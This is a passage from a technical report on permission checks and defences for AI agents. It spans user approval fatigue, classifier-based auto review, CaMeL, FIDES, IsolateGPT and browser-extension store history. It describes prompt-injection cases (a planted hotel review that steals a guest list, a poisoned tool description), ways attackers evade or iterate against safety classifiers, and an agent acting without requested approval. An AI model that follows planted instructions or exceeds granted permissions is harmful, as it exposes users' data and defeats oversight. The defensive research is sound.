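These rates alone do not show that people are careless, because most requests are harmless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex, which cannot get tired, approves about 99% of the actions it checks. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents to them, but people may reject a plan because they dislike the design.

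Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic published the result to justify a change to its product. The testers had none of their own files at risk, which may have made them less careful, though they knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

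People did much better in a simulation reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised an assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

| How the assistant got permission | Average requests shown | Out-of-task requests approved |
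|---|---|---|
| The user decided on every action | 18 | 40% |
| A model allowed some actions and passed on the rest | 10 | 46% |
| The user wrote standing rules first | 10.9 | 67% |

The requests used plain language and named the data, recipient or amount involved, while a coding agent often shows a raw command. Harmful actions were also far more common than in ordinary use, so participants had more reason to stay alert. Either difference could explain why they did better than Anthropic's testers. Not every approval was a mistake, because the assistant was offering extras rather than carrying out an attack, and some people may have wanted it to call the airport to confirm a flight.

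The standing rules failed mainly because participants avoided deciding in advance. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Most then approved the resulting requests, yet they felt as much in control as everyone else. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found similar overconfidence among 36 people supervising a programming agent, who were often very confident in work that contained hidden defects.

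### What repetition does

In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been quicker or less careful to begin with.

Other evidence also suggests that repetition reduces attention. Of the 107 software practitioners who answered questions about permissions in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), about a third said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth said they approved requests by default. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and they wrote fewer comments, while approval of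 code written by people fell. Yu thinks habit under a growing workload explains these figures better than reviewers learning to trust the agents for good reason, though that is also possible.

Many users turn off permission requests. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that users had turned on automatic approval in 80 of them. In 31 reports, some of which also involved automatic approval, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. OpenAI explains that ChatGPT's approval cards include a button that approves both the current action and future low-risk actions on the same account, which can reduce later requests.

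### Two requests that each look reasonable

Even an attentive user can miss a cross-tool attack, because each request shows only one tool call, and the harm depends on where the data came from and where it will go next.

Suppose someone organising a company trip asks an assistant to arrange a group booking through a hotel's web page. A stranger has posted a review on that page with planted text saying that group bookings require a guest list, and giving an email address that contains the hotel's name. The assistant asks for permission twice:

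1. To open a file called "Guest list, October trip".
2. To email that file to the group bookings address.

The guest list contains passport numbers, and the address it would go to belongs to the attacker. But opening the list and sending it to the hotel both make sense for a group booking. The user would have seen almost the same two requests if the hotel had published its own address on the page. Reading them more carefully would not help much, because neither one shows where the address came from.

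A better email request would display the passport numbers and warn that the address came from a guest review. The host can easily show the file's contents, but tracing the address is harder because the model reads the hotel's text and the guest's review together and can combine them in its own words. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval systems, found that most requests in deployed products show only a single line with the raw command.

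Users also pay less attention to read requests, even though data theft usually begins with a read. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully, and 98.1% were more comfortable granting read-only access. Still, 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, which would prevent many of these attacks if people kept to it.

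### What requests are still good for

People are better at judging actions whose harm is visible in the request itself. In Yan's simulation, participants who decided on every action refused to post publicly about their travel roughly 79% of the time and to permanently delete an old timesheet roughly 65% of the time. Both actions can be impossible to undo, and participants could judge them without knowing what had prompted the assistant to suggest them.

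If the host stores each approval request with its inputs and the user's answer, an investigator can later work out what was sent and when. The record is weaker evidence of what the user intended, since the user may have clicked without reading. A vendor could also use it to shift blame to the user, much as Anthropic answered LayerX by pointing to permissions the user had already granted.

Designers often suggest making fewer requests and showing more in each one, but the evidence is mixed. In Yan's simulation, participants who received 10 requests approved slightly more of the out-of-task actions than those who received 18, so fewer requests did not make them more careful. What a request covers may matter more. Yan proposes remembering approved recipients and asking only about new ones, which would draw attention to the attacker's address in the guest-list example. Some systems have the user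 approve a whole plan instead of each step. If the user approves the plan before the agent reads the hotel page, and the host enforces it, text planted on the page cannot add an email without a new request. The simulation did not test either design.

### Replacing the user with a classifier

Coding agents increasingly have another model decide on permission requests. Anthropic released a preview of auto mode for Claude Code on 24 March 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). In August it made auto mode the default on several plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. Anthropic cited its approval figures and the experiment with paid testers as reasons, so this is a clear case of a vendor changing a permission model in response to findings.

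The model that checks the agent's actions, called a classifier, receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action, and withholds tool results so that text planted in them cannot reach the classifier directly. A separate check scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious ones. Some actions, such as reading files and editing within the project, skip the classifier. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

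In the guest-list example, the classifier could detect that the user never supplied the email address. Its default rules treat sending data to a service the user has not named as a reason to block, so it might well stop the theft. But it would have the same reason to block an email to the hotel's real address, because it has no information about which part of the page the address came from. Anthropic accepts this loss of information in order to make the classifier more resistant to prompt injection. It has since given the classifier more information about where code is sent, and the classifier now checks whether the receiving repository is public, private or trusted before Claude uploads code.

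The main gain from auto mode is consistency. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers, however long the session had lasted. The testers caught only six commands that it missed, so asking them as well would have added very little. Willison noted that auto mode would still have let 11% through.

Automatic review also greatly reduces interruptions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with OpenAI's own use of Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox and 720 needed review. The reviewing model approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found another way to proceed in four of the seven denied cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

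Reported error rates vary enormously:

| Test | Harmful or unauthorised actions missed | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real actions in Claude Code | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Anthropic, artificial data thefts | 5.7% of 1,000 | Not applicable |
| OpenAI, artificial cases of Codex exceeding its task | 9.7% | Not applicable |
| Outside test, Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
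| Outside test, Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Outside test, Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

The outside figures come from *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (November 2026). Many of its tasks asked agents to cancel jobs or clean up files when the user had authorised only certain targets. Such cases are harder to judge than an obvious theft. The test also had Codex seek approval for changes inside its sandbox, which OpenAI's reviewer does not normally check. The results therefore don't rank the products reliably, but they show how badly a checker can do when the action is ordinary and only its target is wrong.

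Anthropic found the same weakness when it examined its classifier's misses. In most of them, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. Stricter settings also block more harmless actions. The first stage of Anthropic's classifier missed only 6.6% of the real dangerous actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding a second stage reduced the false blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%.

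Results on prompt injection tests are better, but they partly reflect the agent's own resistance. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. With permission checks off, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so auto mode's classifier had almost nothing to stop. The same attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access and 5.83% with automatic review, so OpenAI's reviewer helped considerably. But Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers have misled the reviewer into approving commands and that it offers no guarantees.

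Attackers can test variations of an attack against a shared classifier from their own accounts until one passes, then use it against many people. Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's classifier in a similar way so that Anthropic could strengthen it, and the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. Neither a classifier nor a user can detect what doesn't appear in a tool call, such as the blind copy that the fake Postmark server added in its own code.

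Users may also not know that a model is deciding for them. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June and found that Claude sometimes acted without asking even under the setting "Needs approval". In one case it created an email draft and said it had inferred permission from the user's request. A draft does little harm, but users could rule out such decisions only by blocking the tool entirely. Codex had a separate switch for automatic review, which was off by default.

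## Limits on combining tools, in theory and in tests

Users and classifiers judge an agent's tool calls one at a time. Composition limits restrict how those calls can be combined, even if the model has been manipulated. They address a problem that predates language models.

### A compiler with two sources of authority

Norm Hardy coined the term "confused deputy" in 1988. *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had given its compiler, a program that translates users' code into a form the computer can run, permission to write to a system directory where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote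 the billing records.

The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when written, but it became unsafe when Tymshare gave the compiler an extra permission for a different purpose. Checking for the billing file's name would not have solved the problem, because the directory held other sensitive files. Tymshare first let the compiler specify which of its two authorities it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which both identify a file and grant the right to use it. Without a capability for the billing file, a user could not have directed the compiler to it.

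A web reader becomes unsafe in the same way when the host also gains access to a mailbox. In their study of tool chains, Zhao and colleagues assume that the host, the model and every server are secure in isolation, and the attack still works. They say this is because nothing separates retrieved text from later tool calls, and nothing restricts the tools to the access a task needs. Of the 1,360 servers they examined, 370 (27%) had a tool that could play a part in a theft.

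### Willison's three ingredients and Meta's Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that combining private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate outward lets an attacker steal the data. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, because the attacker then has nothing to steal, no way to give instructions or no way to receive the data. Outward communication is especially hard to block, because even a link for the user to click can carry data. Willison faults MCP for encouraging people to mix tools from different sources, and argues that vendors cannot protect those who do.

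Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's rule and a similarly named policy for the Chromium browser. An agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes state or communicates externally.

Meta's rule covers more kinds of harm than Willison's three ingredients do. LayerX's calendar attack, for example, ran code on the user's computer and could succeed without the ability to send data out, Willison's third ingredient. The attack still had all three of Meta's properties, because the command runner could both access a sensitive system, the user's computer, and change it.

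Meta's rule is also more flexible. Willison tells users to avoid the combination entirely, whereas Meta allows all three properties if the agent is supervised through human approval or another reliable check. An agent may also change its access partway through a session. For example, it could browse the web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

Neither rule guarantees that an agent with only two of the properties is safe. Suppose an agent reads public comments and posts to a company's public account. It handles no private data, but a commenter could still make it post something abusive. Meta's rule forbids this design only if the account counts as a sensitive system.

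### Counting the dangerous combinations

Suppose a host offers 20 tools. Five read private data, six take in untrusted content, four send data out, and the other five do none of these. No tool does more than one. There are 5 × 6 × 4 = 120 dangerous triples, each made up of one tool of each kind, and adding one more tool that sends data would create another 30. A marketplace can review and label the 20 tools instead of reviewing every triple, and the host can then prevent all three labels from being active in one session.

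That rule is easy to check, but it excludes a great deal. A random set of three tools is dangerous about 11% of the time (120 of 1,140). Larger sets are much more likely to contain all three ingredients. Of the 1,048,576 possible sets of any size, the number with at least one tool of each dangerous kind is

(2⁵ − 1) × (2⁶ − 1) × (2⁴ − 1) × 2⁵ = 937,440,

or 89%. People do not choose tools at random, but anyone who switches on everything will always break the rule.

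Real tools also combine functions. A mail tool, for example, can both read and send messages, so the host would have to label each operation separately and perhaps allow reading without sending. Researchers have therefore looked for designs that restrict how data moves between tools while leaving more tools available.

### Giving each app its own compartment

Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024), in *IsolateGPT*, run every app in a separate compartment, called a spoke, with its own instance of the model. A trusted program called the hub connects the spokes. A request to email a report from a cloud drive works like this:

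1. The hub reads the user's request and plans which apps it needs, in this case mail and the cloud drive.
2. It starts the mail spoke and gives it only the data the user agrees to share.
3. The mail spoke asks the hub for a function that can fetch a file.
4. The hub supplies a fixed format for the request and compares the request with its own plan.
5. The user approves or refuses the request. If the hub's plan did not include it, the user also sees a warning.
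6. The hub passes the request to the cloud drive's spoke and, with the user's consent, returns the answer.

Ordinary software carries the messages between compartments, so planted text cannot make it skip a step. The design also protects against hostile tool descriptions. In one test, a ride-hailing app's description included an instruction to add $10 to a rival's fares. The attack worked in an ordinary agent but failed in IsolateGPT, where the rival ran in a different compartment and a third compartment, with no app in it, compared the fares.

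IsolateGPT's design guarantees that one app can influence another only through the hub. It assumes that the hub is uncompromised, that the marketplace has reviewed each app's functions and message formats, and that users judge requests well. Software can check that a message contains a valid date or number, but the user has to screen free text. The design does not cover attacks within a single app, so it would not have stopped the GitHub or Supabase attacks.

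Wu and colleagues tried 1,598 attacks using GPT-4. Without isolation, 20.2% succeeded. With isolation, 7.6% led to a permission request, always with a warning, and could go further only if the user approved. No users took part, so the test does not show how many would have refused. People often approve dangerous requests, though they might pay more attention to a warning that appears only on unexpected ones.

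On benchmark tasks that used apps, IsolateGPT was as accurate as the ordinary agent. Its overhead was under 30% for three-quarters of the queries, but tasks using several apps took an average of 65 seconds instead of 30. In a sample of queries, it cost 1.85 times as much to run. The researchers granted permissions automatically in the timing tests, so the times exclude the user's reading and clicking.

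### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted text

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, prevents untrusted text from changing the agent's plan. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it after what he called "alarmingly little progress" on the problem. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

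1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program.
2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. If the plan needs a detail from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a second, quarantined model that has no tools.
4. The interpreter stores the answer with tags that record where it came from and who may read it.
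5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, its inputs and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

A user might ask the agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and email him that a meeting is at 3 pm. A planted message in the channel cannot add a mailbox search, because the plan already exists, but it can still cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address as Bob's. The tags help here because a policy can block mail to an address taken from an untrusted message.

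The same tags could help with the guest-list attack by blocking an address that came from the hotel's page. But the web tool would have to label the hotel's own text differently from guests' reviews to let the hotel's real address through.

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot determine which tools the agent calls, and that a value reaches a tool only if the policy allows it. The protection from the second guarantee depends on how well the policy is written. Both guarantees also depend on the user's request and the tools being trustworthy, so they don't cover poisoned tool descriptions.

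Planning in advance requires information about the format of each tool's results, because the privileged model must write code to handle them before receiving any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, reports that the tool descriptions in two benchmarks lacked this information and that it had to be added. The paper describes this as a modest, one-time job, but a marketplace with thousands of publishers would have another listing requirement to set and check.

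CaMeL also checks each call only when the program reaches it, so a long task can fail near the end. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before any tool runs and prompts the model to repair a plan that breaks a rule. It can enforce rules about the order of events, such as requiring approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. It simplifies loops when checking a plan, so it may reject some safe plans.

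### Following a mail task through a label check

Microsoft's FIDES lets the agent choose its next step after each result, as ordinary agents do, but attaches labels to the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes two labels, one for whether the data is trusted and one for who may read it. Anything made partly from untrusted data is labelled untrusted. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

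FIDES uses two main rules. The trusted-action rule requires that the agent chose the action without influence from untrusted data, and that important inputs such as the recipient are also trusted. The permitted-flow rule requires that data go only to people who are already allowed to read it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, allows a tool to send data if either rule is satisfied.

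Suppose Priya asks her agent to summarise her three latest emails and send the summary to her manager, Dana. Priya and Dana are both allowed to read the first two. The third is from a stranger and contains a planted instruction for the agent to send him a confidential contract.

1. Priya's request is trusted, so the agent starts in a trusted context and fetches the emails.
2. FIDES stores the bodies of the emails as untrusted data. The main model sees only placeholders for them, so its context stays trusted.
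3. A quarantined model without tools writes the summary. The summary is untrusted, and only Priya may read it, because she is the only person allowed to read all three emails.
4. The main model asks to send the summary to Dana. This is not a permitted flow, since Dana may not read the third email. It is a trusted action, because the decision to send the message and the choice of recipient came from Priya. FIDES allows it.

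Suppose the main model opens the emails itself, which makes its context untrusted. If it follows the planted text and tries to send the contract to the stranger, the message fails both rules and FIDES blocks it. But the summary for Dana would now fail both rules too, so the host would have to refuse it or ask Priya.

The main model can sometimes get the information it needs without opening an email. To decide whether to create a calendar entry, it can have the quarantined model check the email for a meeting request and accept only yes or no as the result. A one-word answer leaves little room for hostile instructions, so a policy can allow it to influence the next step.

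FIDES guarantees that confidential data cannot flow directly to anyone the policy does not allow to read it. An attacker who can see which tools the agent uses may still infer something about the data from those choices. Blocking such indirect leaks would forbid too many useful tool calls. The labels also do not ensure that the summary is true. The stranger's email could cause the quarantined model to write falsely that a project has been cancelled, and Dana would receive that claim from Priya's account.

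Like CaMeL, FIDES assumes the tools and their descriptions are trustworthy and the policies are correct. It also needs accurate labels. Its checks end once the host makes the call, so they would not have stopped the fake Postmark server.

### What the protection costs

Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and a set of attacks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. In the evaluation by Costa and colleagues, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent running GPT-4o, while 21 succeeded against FIDES without its policy checks and none with them. The researchers had labelled every field used in the benchmark's attacks as untrusted, but a host would have to label its data without knowing which fields attackers would use.

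The checks greatly reduced the number of ordinary tasks the agents completed:

| Agent, with no attack under way | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75% | 70% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37% | 73% | 37.5% | 20% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59% | 41% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Better models may reduce the loss. With OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, because o1 handled the placeholders better.

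*SecureClaw* (2026) found a similar trade-off with CaMeL. The study used 629 AgentDojo attacks to compare CaMeL with two less restrictive defences: Progent, which controls an agent's privileges, and the study's own design.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 0% | 29.9% |
| SecureClaw | 0.64% | 60.8% |
| Progent | 3.82% | 60.8% |

*CapLite* (2026) tested 15 models and found that CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935 attacks. CaMeL used an average of 93,700 tokens (the units of text that models process) per run, compared with 28,000 for an undefended agent. CapLite, the study's own design, stopped every attack with 17,100 tokens and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL. Three less restrictive defences completed more tasks but let through between 214 and 676 attacks. Both studies found that CaMeL is very secure but expensive to run, though independent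 tests would be useful because both compared it with their own designs.

Other measurements also suggest that CaMeL roughly triples the amount of text a model processes. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median AgentDojo task needed 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens. The increase can be much larger for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), CaMeL wrote about 35 times as much output as the undefended agent on 17 tasks, partly because its plans had to cover many possible screens. The defended agent could make several attempts at each task, which may also have raised the total.

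Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparing agents only by completed tasks is unfair to these designs, because an ordinary agent needs a person to approve its important actions. They counted how many approvals each agent would need, using OpenAI's o3-mini model. Prudentia, their improvement on FIDES, gives the model the rules so that it can take them into account when planning.

| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Approvals needed across all completed tasks |
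|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

This is probably the strongest practical argument for labels, because people judge repeated requests poorly. Prudentia also reduces approvals by letting the user mark a piece of untrusted data as trusted. If an email contains a ten-item to-do list, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. But if the user misses planted text in that email, the agent can act on it without asking again. The researchers assumed that users would refuse harmful requests, so their figures do not include such mistakes.

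*INFUSE* (2026) reported much less favourable results. Neither a CaMeL-style control nor Progent clearly reduced successful attacks on agents that worked through a command line. The study tested five models on 200 combinations of attack and task for each defence. Progent cut the number of completed tasks by 64–75% on three of the four models with usable figures.

One possible reason is that a single shell command can read a file, change it and send it elsewhere, so rules set for each tool can do little to separate these actions. *INFUSE* limits its conclusion to its own adaptations of the two defences. Still, a host that gives an agent a general-purpose command tool should not assume that AgentDojo results will apply to that tool.

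CaMeL and FIDES treat tool descriptions as trusted input, so poisoned descriptions need a different defence. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) proposes one called Tool-Guard, which isolates the planning stage. Tool-Guard improved resistance to cross-tool poisoning on AgentDojo while using less than half as many tokens as Progent.

### Training and filters against attackers who adapt

Other defences train the model to ignore planted instructions or use a filter to detect them. They are easier to add because the agent can keep its tools and its usual way of working. But filters can block legitimate work. In *AgentSys* (2026), a detector from ProtectAI scored 93.16% for security, but the agent completed only 40.64% of its ordinary tasks. Spotlighting, which marks outside text so the model can recognise it, let the agent complete 59.85% of those tasks but scored only 64.78% for security.

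Such scores can fall sharply when the attacker changes tactics. *AutoDojo* (2026) generated new attacks in response to each defence. A filter called PIGuard had stopped every fixed attack on every model, but the study found that adaptive attacks often succeeded where fixed ones had failed. The study rated CaMeL the most effective defence overall, because rewording an attack doesn't change where the data came from. But CaMeL also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

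Kolluri and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which attackers who adapted to a combination of two training-based defences succeeded every time, and bypassed 12 other defences about as easily. Willison objects to filters for a related reason. Vendors often advertise that their products catch 95% of attacks, but he calls that "very much a failing grade" in web security, where an attacker can keep trying until something gets through.

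Training is still useful where fixed rules are unsuitable. In *INFUSE*, the only added defence that clearly helped acted on the model itself. A model that ignores most planted text also makes fewer requests that a fixed rule must block, so the two approaches can work together.

### What hosts have adopted

Vendors have mostly deployed simpler limits than these designs. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode restricts ways to send data out, and GitHub's lockdown mode for its MCP server keeps out text from strangers. Each mode weakens one of Willison's three ingredients, but only if users or administrators turn it on. OpenAI is retiring its apps-or-actions rule along with custom GPTs, and its rule on tool independence lets users combine plugins.

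Hosts have relied more on approval requests. In February 2026, Kolluri and colleagues gave Codex, Anthropic's computer-use agent and GitHub Copilot as examples. Copilot's chat in the Visual Studio Code editor could run read-only tools without approval but needed it for others.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) comes close to Hardy's diagnosis in telling companies that a valid credential does not establish which actions are authorised. It advises security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for, but customers would still need software to enforce this guidance.

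Developers can already experiment with the research designs, because Wu and colleagues released IsolateGPT's code, including a version for the LlamaIndex framework, and Microsoft published code for FIDES. The code helps people who build hosts much more than people who use them, since someone who connects two tools to ChatGPT cannot replace the software that controls how their data flows.

Marketplaces could help by supplying labels. Costa and colleagues had to write wrappers to label the data each tool returned, which would be a large job for a host with thousands of third-party tools. Meta suggests that MCP tools declare which of its three properties they have, so that developers know in advance whether a call will succeed, fail or need approval. Marketplaces would have to check these declarations, as they now check annotations.

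### The tasks people want most

The main objection to these limits is that people install several tools because they want to combine them. Meta's example is an email assistant, which needs all three properties to read messages from strangers, search old mail for context and send replies. Meta admits that some "highly sought-after" uses will not fit its rule easily, such as agents that work in the background when nobody is available to approve their actions.

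The objection is weaker against designs that track data than against rules that switch tools off. Costa and colleagues sorted the AgentDojo tasks by whether the main model had to see a tool's results before it could choose the next step. The model could choose without seeing them in 95% of the office tasks and 90% of the travel tasks, including tasks that used mail and outside text together. An ideal version of FIDES could complete all of these under its rules. This suggests that many useful combinations do not require untrusted text to direct the agent, although the benchmark is not a sample of what people ask for.

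The figures were much lower for banking (56%) and Slack (57%). Many of the banking tasks told the agent to follow instructions in a file, for example to make a payment. In a prompt injection, too, outside text decides what the agent does. Labeling the instructions as coming from the file does not show whether the user would agree with them. For these tasks, the host still has to ask the user or accept the risk.

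## What browser extension stores learned

A browser extension is a small program, such as an ad blocker, that changes how a browser works. Users find extensions in marketplaces such as the Chrome Web Store and Mozilla's add-ons site for Firefox. *Browser Extension (In)Security* (Fass, 2026) counts about 250,000 extensions for Chrome alone, with almost 2 billion active users in total. Google and Mozilla began restricting extensions long before AI tools existed, and some of their rules have been in force long enough to show what they prevent.

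### Chrome's 2010 design and the flaws it left

Early Firefox extensions ran with the user's full privileges, so they could read any file or start another program. Barth, Saxena and Boodman (2010), in *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities*, studied 25 popular ones and found that 88% needed less power than they had. They were mainly concerned about honest developers whose mistakes a hostile website could exploit. Chrome adopted their design, which has three parts:

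- Each extension lists the permissions it needs, such as access to bookmarks or to one website, and the browser refuses it anything else.
- The part of the extension that works inside web pages, called a content script, runs separately from the core, which holds the permissions. The two communicate by sending messages.
- Each content script runs in an "isolated world". As Boodman (2010), in *Academic paper on Chromium extensions*, explains, several programs can change the same page and see one another's changes, but cannot exchange references to each other's code.

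For *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture*, Carlini, Felt and Wagner (2012) reviewed 100 extensions by hand, half of them the most popular and half random. They found 70 flaws in 40 of them. Isolated worlds worked best, since only three extensions had a flaw in a content script. Permissions limited the damage from other flaws. An attacker could take over the core of 27 extensions, but fewer than half of those would give the attacker access to every website.

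Separating the core from the content scripts achieved less, partly because some developers undid the separation. Of 61 extensions with otherwise safe content scripts, 23 would have let a compromised script use some of the core's permissions by sending the core a message. AdBlock's core ran whichever function the message named, including one that could run any code. OpenAI's ban on generic executors addresses a similar design in plugins.

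The Google Voice browser extension had a flaw similar to the permission problem in ChatGPT's first plugins. It asked users to confirm each phone call, but it put the confirmation box inside the web page, so a hostile page could click the button without the user and place the call.

Most of the flaws in extensions' cores came from scripts or data fetched over unencrypted connections, which someone on the same public Wi-Fi could alter. 31 of the 100 extensions had flaws that their developers could have avoided by following simple advice, so Carlini and colleagues recommended compulsory bans. They calculated that banning unencrypted scripts and inline scripts, which are embedded directly in a page, would prevent 47 of the 50 core flaws. The ban on inline scripts would initially break 79 of the 100 extensions, but developers could repair them without major changes.

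Starting with version 18, Chrome required extensions that used its new features to follow a policy on scripts. Carlini and colleagues report that their study partly motivated the change, which makes this one of the clearer links between a security finding and a marketplace rule.

### Malicious extensions in Google's store

Chrome's design offered little protection against a dishonest developer. Heule (2015) pointed out that a malicious extension could easily leak the data it had permission to read. Carlini and colleagues had excluded malicious extensions from their study because stopping them requires other methods, such as scanning the store.

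*Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions* (Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues, 2015) reports that WebEval, a scanning system Google built, detected 9,523 malicious extensions in three years, nearly 10% of all those submitted. The paper puts WebEval's detection rate at 96.5% and says Google removed half of the malware within 25 minutes of its creation. But fewer than 100 extensions that escaped immediate detection together reached more than 50 million users.

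Those extensions made up only about 1% of the malicious ones. A store can therefore catch nearly every bad listing and still expose many people, because one popular extension can do more harm than thousands that few people install. Most counts of malicious AI skills also cover listings rather than installs, so they don't show how many people were exposed.

Harmful extensions remained a problem after WebEval. *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) found that extensions with security problems had stayed in the store for years and affected almost 350 million users. That figure includes users of extensions that were vulnerable but not malicious, so not all of those users were necessarily harmed.

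Machine learning has not solved the problem either. *It's not Easy* (2025) trained three classifiers on 7,140 extensions that Google had flagged as malicious and 63,598 harmless ones. The classifiers did well on extensions from the same period but raised more than a thousand alarms on newer ones. The researchers confirmed 68 malicious extensions that had passed Google's checks and concluded that extensions change enough over time to make older training data unreliable.

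### Mozilla's compulsory signing

Firefox users could install extensions from any website, and many had extensions they never chose. Other software installed these to change the user's home page or insert advertisements. Mozilla could remotely disable extensions it knew were harmful through a blocklist, but developers found ways around it. In February 2015, Mozilla announced that Firefox would accept only extensions that it had checked and signed. Developers could still distribute signed extensions from their own sites.

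Many developers asked for a setting to turn the signing requirement off. Mozilla replied in *The Case for Extension Signing* (2015) that unwanted software could change any such setting and present the change as the user's choice. With the rule built into Firefox, that software would have to alter the browser itself, and security companies would be more likely to treat it as malware if it did. AI hosts face a similar problem when malware adds a hook to a coding agent's settings file.

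Mozilla also refused to let developers sign their own extensions, because it could not then scan the code. Critics objected to the extra work and to Mozilla's central control. One commenter, who worked for a government contractor, said their employer could not legally give its private extensions to a third party. Mozilla kept developer versions of Firefox that allowed unsigned extensions.

Mozilla began enforcing its extension-signing rule later than planned. *Add-ons/Extension Signing* records one delay, from Firefox 46 to Firefox 47, and the rule took effect for ordinary users in Firefox 48, in August 2016.

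### Firefox extensions that misused one another

Old Firefox extensions could also attack through each other, much as AI tools can. They all shared one JavaScript namespace, so any extension could call another's functions. *CrossFire* (Buyukkayhan, Onarlioglu and colleagues, 2016) describes a malicious extension that uses one legitimate extension to download a program and another to run it. The malicious extension contains no dangerous commands itself, so a reviewer reading its code could easily approve it.

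The researchers express the condition for such an attack in set notation. Let *A* be the capabilities the attack needs, and *C*ₑ the capabilities that an installed extension *e* exposes to others. The attack is possible when

*A* ⊆ ⋃ *C*ₑ,

where the union covers every installed extension. An extension's safety therefore depends on what else the user has installed, just as a mail tool's does.

Nine of the ten most popular Firefox extensions had flaws that another extension could exploit. To test Mozilla's review, researchers submitted an extension of about 50 lines that secretly used NoScript, a popular script blocker, to open a web address. The extension passed the full human review, and Mozilla accepted it two days later. One test is not enough to estimate how often the review fails, but the researchers had not disguised the code.

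Isolation greatly reduced the problem. Mozilla's newer Jetpack system kept extensions' modules separate unless a developer explicitly exposed a function, and only five of the 1,028 Jetpack extensions had flaws of this kind.

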